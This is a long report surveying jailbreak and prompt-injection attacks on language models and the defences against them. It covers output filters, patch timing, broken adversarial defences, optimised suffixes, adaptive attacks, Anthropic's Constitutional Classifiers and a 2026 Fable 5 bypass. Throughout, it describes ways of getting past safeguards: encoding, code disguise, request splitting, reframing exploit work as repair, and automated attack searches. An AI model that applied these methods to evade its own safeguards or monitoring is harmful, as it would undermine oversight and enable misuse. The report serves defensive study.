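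Filters did better when they checked the model's answer as well as the prompt, since a disguised request can still get an undisguised answer. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard on prompts alone. The filter caught 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 20% after a method called CodeChameleon had disguised them as programming tasks, and 12% when they were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. In Xin's test on GPT-4o, LlamaGuard caught 39% of CodeChameleon's prompts and 85% of the answers, and only 13% got past both checks.

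Most of the ten methods were designed to get past a model's refusals rather than a separate filter. Xin and colleagues also had too small a budget to try each attack many times. Their results therefore show that many published jailbreaks would fail against a product with a good filter, but not how long the filter would hold against attackers who adapted to it.

### How many answers a jailbreak yields before the patch

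Even a good filter update can't take back the answers an attacker has already received. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through this problem for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit.

The developer collects jailbreaks from its own output filter, the internet and a bug bounty programme, and retrains its model and filters on them every 24 hours. The attacker is a lone novice who needs more than two weeks to carry out a large-scale attack. The safety case assumes experts have judged that such a person would not benefit from more than three harmful answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day.

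If the developer notices a jailbreak before the next update and the update stops it, the jailbreak yields at most three useful answers. An attacker who finds it at a random point between updates has 12 hours left on average, enough for one or two. More generally,

useful answers = answers per day × days until a patch works

The delay includes the time the developer takes to notice the jailbreak. The table applies the formula to longer delays and adds a column for an attacker whose script collects one answer a minute.

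| Days until a patch works | Answers at three a day | Answers at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,440 |
| 7 | 21 | 10,080 |
| 18 | 54 | 25,920 |
| 30 | 90 | 43,200 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 patch took 18 days. If a model with the same weakness had stayed online for that long, even the slow attacker could have collected 54 answers.

The gap between the last two columns shows how much depends on the limit of three answers a day. This is a limit on how many answers the attacker can use, and the jailbreak may supply far more. The limit is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last practical step, since a novice would not yet know what to ask next. Someone who could plan the questions in advance could ask them all on the first day and read the answers later. Account bans would make this harder, because a burst of harmful requests is easy to spot.

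Clymer and colleagues build the same limit into their tests. During testing, the developer updates its safeguards after three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Otherwise, a red-team member with a working jailbreak could get through all the test questions in one sitting. If real attackers can use more than three answers a day, the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

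The formula also assumes that the patch stops the technique. If the patch stops only the exact text and the attacker can reword it in an hour, the attacker loses one hour a day and still gets three answers. Daily patches reduce the total only if the attacker takes longer to find a new jailbreak than the developer takes to close the old one.

For problems that patching does not solve, the imaginary developer allows itself a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access to the model. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak that nobody could patch took three months to push the risk above the limit, so responding within a month was soon enough. The simulation used illustrative numbers, and a month would be too long if the risk rose fast enough.

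This approach can fail when a handful of answers is enough to cause serious harm, because the attacker may have them before the first update. *Rapid Response* and the safety case both describe this limitation, and Clymer and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

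## Defences that were published and then broken, from image classifiers to language models

Daily retraining helps only after someone has noticed an attack. Researchers have also looked for defences that would stop attacks nobody has seen yet. They publish these defences in detail, often with code, so other researchers can design attacks against them. Most defences tested this way have failed, a pattern that began with image recognition, years before ChatGPT.

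### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. The attacker usually uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the label, and makes many small changes in the direction that favours a wrong label.

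By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label these pictures correctly, so researchers began trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers of the previous year and evaded them all. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even when the attack ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

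One of the ten defences was a classifier with an extra category for adversarial pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the pictures that Carlini and Wagner had made to fool the original classifier. They then ran the same attack program on the new classifier, and it succeeded every time while altering the pictures only about 10% more than before.

The designers of such defences had typically tested them only against static attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a related problem in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined nine defences whose designers claimed protection even against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by changing each picture at random before classifying it. The usual attack programs then failed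 to find adversarial pictures, although these still existed.

Athalye and colleagues estimated a usable gradient by replacing the step that blocked it with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random changes. These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. When used alone, four of the seven left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked pictures.

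The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked pictures during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. With the better of the two, the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly, and the designers' claims held up. Its developer kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned, instead of using only a fixed set.

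Researchers responded to the criticism by adding adaptive tests to their defence papers. The share of papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined.

Static testing explains only the early failures. By 2020 the usual mistake was a weak adaptive test. Many researchers reused an attack that had broken someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the designers had tried, and they used well-known tools. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

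The attackers chose which papers to examine, so these counts are not a failure rate for all defences. But Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had originally selected, so they did not leave out any that survived. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tried several combinations of defences and found them not significantly stronger than their individual parts.

### Optimised suffixes

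In 2023 researchers used the same kind of automated search against language models. They produced the optimised suffix, a string, usually gibberish, added to the end of a request. A program finds the suffix by trying many small changes and keeping those that make a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer.

The program has to read the model's parameters, so Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran it on small open-weight models. They looked for strings that worked with many requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The GPT models may have been more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on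 ChatGPT's answers.

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. According to Fast Company, this gave the companies time to block the exact strings in the paper, but not attacks of this kind in general. Information Age's *ChatGPT help me make a bomb* reported that one widely quoted string no longer worked on ChatGPT or Bard. The New York Times (2023) reported that the researchers had held some strings back. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said, "We have thousands of these."

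Blocking a string does little to stop the search that produced it. The search program chooses at random among promising changes, so each run can end at a different string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Only a tiny fraction will work, but an attacker needs just one that the company hasn't blocked. On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues predicted that some of the published strings would stop working, but that anyone could create a "virtually unlimited" number of new ones.

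Newly generated strings have nevertheless done much worse on later commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested prompt injection suffixes optimised on a small Qwen model. The suffixes succeeded about 25–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

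Old and new results are hard to compare exactly. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), transferred suffixes succeeded on 17% of requests with GPT-4 and 15.5% with GPT-3.5, well below the 84% reported in 2023. But those suffixes succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama 2, so they may have been weak to begin with. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates ranging from 23.7% to 88% for the suffix search on a single version of Llama 2.

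An attacker who can download the target model can search for a suffix on it directly, so the suffix does not need to transfer from another model. The success rate then depends heavily on the target. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that direct search succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's safety training.

The search methods are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published search methods and had them write better ones. The agents' best method got past OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 80% of the time on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The agents' best method against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded every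 time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, although the test only required the model to output one particular word.

The agents mostly recombined existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library of published methods. Publication therefore helped them even though many of the original strings no longer worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, and the agents' success weakens that conclusion.

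### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Carlini and Tramèr were also among the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second*. By October 2025 many designers of language-model defences were again testing them on fixed collections of old attacks, or running general-purpose attack programs without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences of four kinds:

- **Prompts:** Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised.
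- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor try to detect attacks.
- **Secrets:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test on the input, which the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

They tested eight of these on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for an assistant that can use tools. In their adaptive attack, a language model wrote a prompt injection and revised it based on the assistant's response, up to 800 times for each scenario. The table compares the success rates of this attack and a standard fixed attack against the seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model.

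| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
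| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even with no defence, so the fixed test could not show whether any of the defences helped. In the adaptive test, a few did. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference on Gemini. The PIGuard filter protected Gemini best, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it.

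The five defences not in the table did no better. MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence tested on AgentDojo, is itself a model. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% there, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. For the remaining four, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case they tried. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it every time.

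*Learning to Inject* (2026) later used another trained attacker against the 70B version of MetaSecAlign, which resisted nearly all attacks that followed a standard template. The paper's explanation, which probably applies more widely, is that a trained attacker writes texts unlike any fixed set of examples, so it can find gaps in what the model has learned to resist.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, the people as a group succeeded on every one, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. The best individual succeeded on 75%.

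Individual attempts usually failed, however. With MELON in place, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, counting only those where the assistant also finished the user's task. The rate for one version of GPT-5 was 1.1%, so an attacker would need about 90 attempts on average to succeed once if each had the same chance. Many submissions came from beginners or from people trying the same thing repeatedly, so a skilled attacker would probably need fewer.

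When Nasr and colleagues published their results, the newest of the 12 defences were about three months old and the oldest were less than two years old. These ages reflect when a capable team tried to break the defences, not how long the defences could have resisted such a team. Many of them could have failed on the day they came out, since the adaptive attack in the AgentDojo tests typically needed between 13 and 110 tries for its first success, not counting scenarios where it never succeeded.

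The tests favoured the attackers in some ways. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they gave the automated attack each filter's confidence score that a text was malicious. They also left out defences that lock the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the test attacks could not work against that design.

### Defences tested in 2026

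Some designers now test their defences against adaptive attacks, but the tests vary in strength. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that its defence rejected 85% of adaptive attacks on average, compared with 79% and 66% for two other defences. For this test, the researchers reran two general-purpose attacks, GCG and PAIR, on the defended models. An attack designed around the defence's own mechanism might succeed more often.

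The JBShield defence looks inside a model for two signals, one of a harmful request and one of a jailbreak, and blocks a request only when both are strong. Its designers tested it with a suffix attack modified to disturb these signals, which never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. But an attacker only has to suppress one of the signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a search that kept the harm signal low while also weakening the model's tendency to refuse. It succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in the best setting. JBShield's designers had run an adaptive test, but it was too weak, which was the mistake of 2020 rather than that of 2017.

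Derya and Sunar then proposed their own defence, which checks for unusual patterns across several of the model's layers. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This result is promising, but JBShield also did well until someone other than its designers tested it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler defence that held up. The researchers used an automated attacker, which learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, to try to make models reveal embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This probably works best when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password. Writing such a check for every possible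 piece of dangerous advice would be much harder.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind follow-up to *The Attacker Moves Second*, published a year later. Models had improved a great deal by then, and attacks that people had written in a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The one adaptive attack program with public code also very rarely succeeded, even on the previous generation of models. Newer models can therefore resist both old attack strings and an automated technique.

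Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker from a group of AI agents that shared notes and learned from each other's best attempts. It could still reliably make models follow injected instructions, and every model resisted less well when the agents were more capable. Several leading open-weight models resisted especially poorly.

The test was stricter than most because the injected instructions were harmless, such as logging someone's health data while the assistant was booking a tutoring session. A model that obeyed them might still refuse an obviously malicious instruction. The researchers also switched off Gemini's defences outside the model. The results therefore show that models still confuse instructions with data, but not how often an attack would harm a user of Google's products.

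### Does moving second decide the contest?

An attacker who moves second can study the defence before choosing an attack. If the defender has published the code, the attacker can practise on a private copy until an attack works. Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none can succeed. Together, these advantages explain why so many defences failed soon after someone competent attacked them.

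The first advantage, however, belongs to whoever moved last, which is sometimes the defender. When Zou and colleagues disclosed their suffixes, the companies could study and block them. Academics usually move only once, because they publish a defence and go on to other work. A company can respond again, as *Rapid Response* recommends.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notes that a model update can make working attacks obsolete, and that attackers usually have to redesign them by hand. Agents like those in *Claudini* could reduce that work. Defenders can also automate their side, by training models against an attacking model that improves along with them.

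Companies can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets, which most academic tests leave out. Kurakin and colleagues found that limiting the attacking agents to 150 queries, instead of their full budget, reduced their success rate against the most resistant model from 34% to 13%. But 150 queries is more than Nasr and colleagues typically needed in 2025, so a limit that high would not have stopped their attacks on most of the older defences.

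Account bans work in a similar way. If a company bans an account after ten blocked attempts, then by the medians Nasr and colleagues report, an attacker would need two accounts to break the weakest combination of model and defence and eleven to break the strongest. Whether this stops attackers depends on how hard it is to open a new account. An attacker planning a prompt injection can also practise by sending malicious emails to an assistant on their own account, and the company might mistake these emails for ones from a stranger.

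To avoid limits and bans, an attacker can practise on a different system and use only the finished attack on the real one. This does not always work, since optimised suffixes transfer badly to recent commercial models. But *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* describes an attack called STACK, which researchers developed on one set of layered safeguards and then used on another that they could not inspect, where it succeeded 33% of the time. The target was weaker than a commercial system in some respects, with smaller models and less training data, but its filters were stricter, since they could block 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in a real product.

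## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under attack, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses them in its own products and has rebuilt them after successful attacks, so their history shows what happens over several rounds of attack and defense.

### How the classifiers are built

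The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns the list into training data:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, allowed and forbidden, and then answers them.
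2. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

Sangfor's system needs examples of each new disguise. Anthropic instead starts from the forbidden subject, which stays the same under any disguise, and generates many disguises in advance. To cover a new danger, the company can edit its list of forbidden subjects and generate new data.

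The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. This classifier could catch a plain answer even when the question was disguised. An attacker might therefore ask for an encoded answer, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block such requests.

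### Two systems in the 2025 paper

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The top prize was $15,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

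The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants asked a more innocent version of the question, and others got answers so long that they happened to include many of the expected terms. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they added about 19 refusals, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

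So people had attacked only the impractical system. The practical one had been tested only against static attacks, though Anthropic had designed some of these to get past classifiers.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic invited the public to attack a practical version of its Constitutional Classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

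Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which required feeding the model parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The 3,700 hours are a poor guide to how long a successful attack takes, because they combine the time of all participants, including those who failed. A skilled attacker would probably need far less time than that, though a typical participant could have tried for much longer without succeeding.

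The winners used familiar methods, namely ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection. But none of the successful reports in the earlier bounty relied on well-known universal jailbreaks. The classifiers seem to have stopped well-known attacks in their published form, but people could still build new attacks with the same methods.

Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. An automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained them on any attacks those users had found.

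### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further tests revealed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. They could also have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. The output classifier did not receive the question, so it missed the answer's meaning.

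In September 2025 Anthropic described work by US and UK government teams whose automated system had turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The company was using the result to improve its safeguards.

Such attacks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a test of PhD-level science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggested that attackers might find a disguise that reduced the model's performance less.

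Anthropic first switched to a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. This stopped more attacks but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the company then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one.

In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a small calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it writes. It adds almost no computation because Claude has already produced those numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without annoying users.

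The table compares the designs. An attack is "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Universal jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 |
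| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0 |

The final version is clearly cheaper to run, but the evidence that it is the hardest to break is thin. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious attack, after 30 hours. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four in the same number of queries, but they would still find one or none by chance roughly one time in eight. There is stronger evidence that the three newer designs, taken together, are harder to break than the old one. Testers found eight serious attacks on them in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate.

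The zeros in the last column also depend on who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The new design itself reduced false positives by about a third. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

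### Jailbreaks found since May 2025

Anthropic began protecting its most capable models with the classifiers in May 2025. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any such jailbreak since May 2025.

The company counts a jailbreak as "publicly known" if someone could easily find it with an internet search, so the count leaves out any that circulate only in closed groups. Anthropic also gives people a reason to keep their discoveries private, because it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and requires participants in the bounty programme to sign a confidentiality agreement. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part.

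The programme and outside testers found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the newest by February 2026, but the repairs took longer than it had hoped, so an attacker who found one of these jailbreaks independently could use it for longer than Anthropic had planned. The risk report does not give the repair times, so nobody can calculate a half-life from it.

### The UK institute's automated attack

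On 17 February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that had taken months to develop. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries, and it also got past the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute told both companies about the attack before publishing. It withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack. The $330 therefore covers only running a finished tool, and someone starting from the public description would first need weeks or months of expert work to build one. That time would fall if anyone released a working copy.

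Both companies built measures against this attack and continued to test them with UK AISI. The institute does not say what the measures are or how well they work. It warns that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because the attack is a general method that can keep producing new texts.

Later evidence supports the warning. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that this kind of attack still got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier more than 90% of the time, and that the model lost little of its ability. Each exchange was scored separately, so the result does not show whether an attacker would have kept an account long enough to benefit.

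Less specialised attacks do worse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, reports tests in which attackers combined techniques at random or with expert guidance. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best-protected models may therefore withstand attacks by most people but remain vulnerable to a well-equipped team.

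### Monitoring many requests together

If a filter judges each request separately, a failed attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. UK AISI made about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, at roughly a twentieth of a cent each, from accounts exempt from bans. It notes that repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably lead to a ban. It therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

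Bans add the price of replacement accounts to the price of the queries:

cost = queries × price per query + (blocked queries ÷ blocked queries allowed per account) × price per account

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter blocks half of 660,000 queries and the company closes an account after 100 blocks. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. Thousands of accounts sending similar texts would also create a pattern the company could look for.

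Monitoring can still help once an attacker has a jailbreak that gets every message past the filter. Fifty questions about growing bacteria from the same account may together suggest a weapons project, though any one of them may look like coursework. The same strange passage at the start of hundreds of messages would also stand out, even if the filter had classified each message as harmless.

A monitor can also work more slowly than a filter, which has to decide before the user sees the answer. Anthropic's May 2025 safety plan included more powerful classifiers that would check conversations afterwards. A day's delay matters less if the attacker needs help for a long time, and Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

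Even a weak monitor could make such a project risky. Suppose each harmful request that gets past the filter has an independent 5% chance of being caught. An attacker who needs three answers has an 86% chance of escaping notice, but one who needs fifty has only an 8% chance. If the monitor catches the attacker, the company can close the account and use the jailbreak to retrain its filter. The attacker then needs a new account and a new jailbreak.

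The calculation is optimistic, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. Attackers can also split their questions across several accounts. And someone has to investigate the alerts, many of which will come from biologists and safety researchers doing legitimate work.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had "de-emphasized" checking conversations afterwards because the results were not actionable enough. That same month, UK AISI recommended looking for patterns across requests, which checking afterwards doesn't necessarily involve, since a company can review old conversations one at a time. Anthropic later listed offline monitoring among the safeguards that accompany Fable 5's classifiers.

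Monitoring also depends on the company keeping usable records. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged conversations, so nobody reviewed them at the time.

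Anthropic later used another model to search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-team exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors and would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

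## Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026: a reported jailbreak, a withdrawal and a patch

Testers usually reported jailbreaks to Anthropic privately, and the company fixed them while its models stayed in use. But in June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to two models being taken offline for nearly three weeks. The government and the company disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the patch made the public model less useful for ordinary programming.

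| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about a bypass |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
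| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology filters |

### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic considers it better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so it was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that Anthropic trusts to look for flaws in their own software. Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked risky requests about hacking and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

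SC Media reports that before the launch, participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks, but no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8, mostly on simple tasks.

According to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within 48 hours of launch. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also found a bypass and told Anthropic.

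*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it thought users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

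The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalls spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed as the first use of export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

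The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

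### What the bypass produced

Amazon's report circulated privately. The main public descriptions of it come from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It cooperated when they presented the task as fixing the code, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the fixes.

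Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers nothing that required Fable 5's unusual abilities.

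### The dispute over severity

The government worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

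Moussouris thinks the researchers had not bypassed anything important. Defenders routinely find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and in her view a company cannot block requests for help with this work without making its model worse at defence. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that people could reproduce the findings with other commercial and open models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

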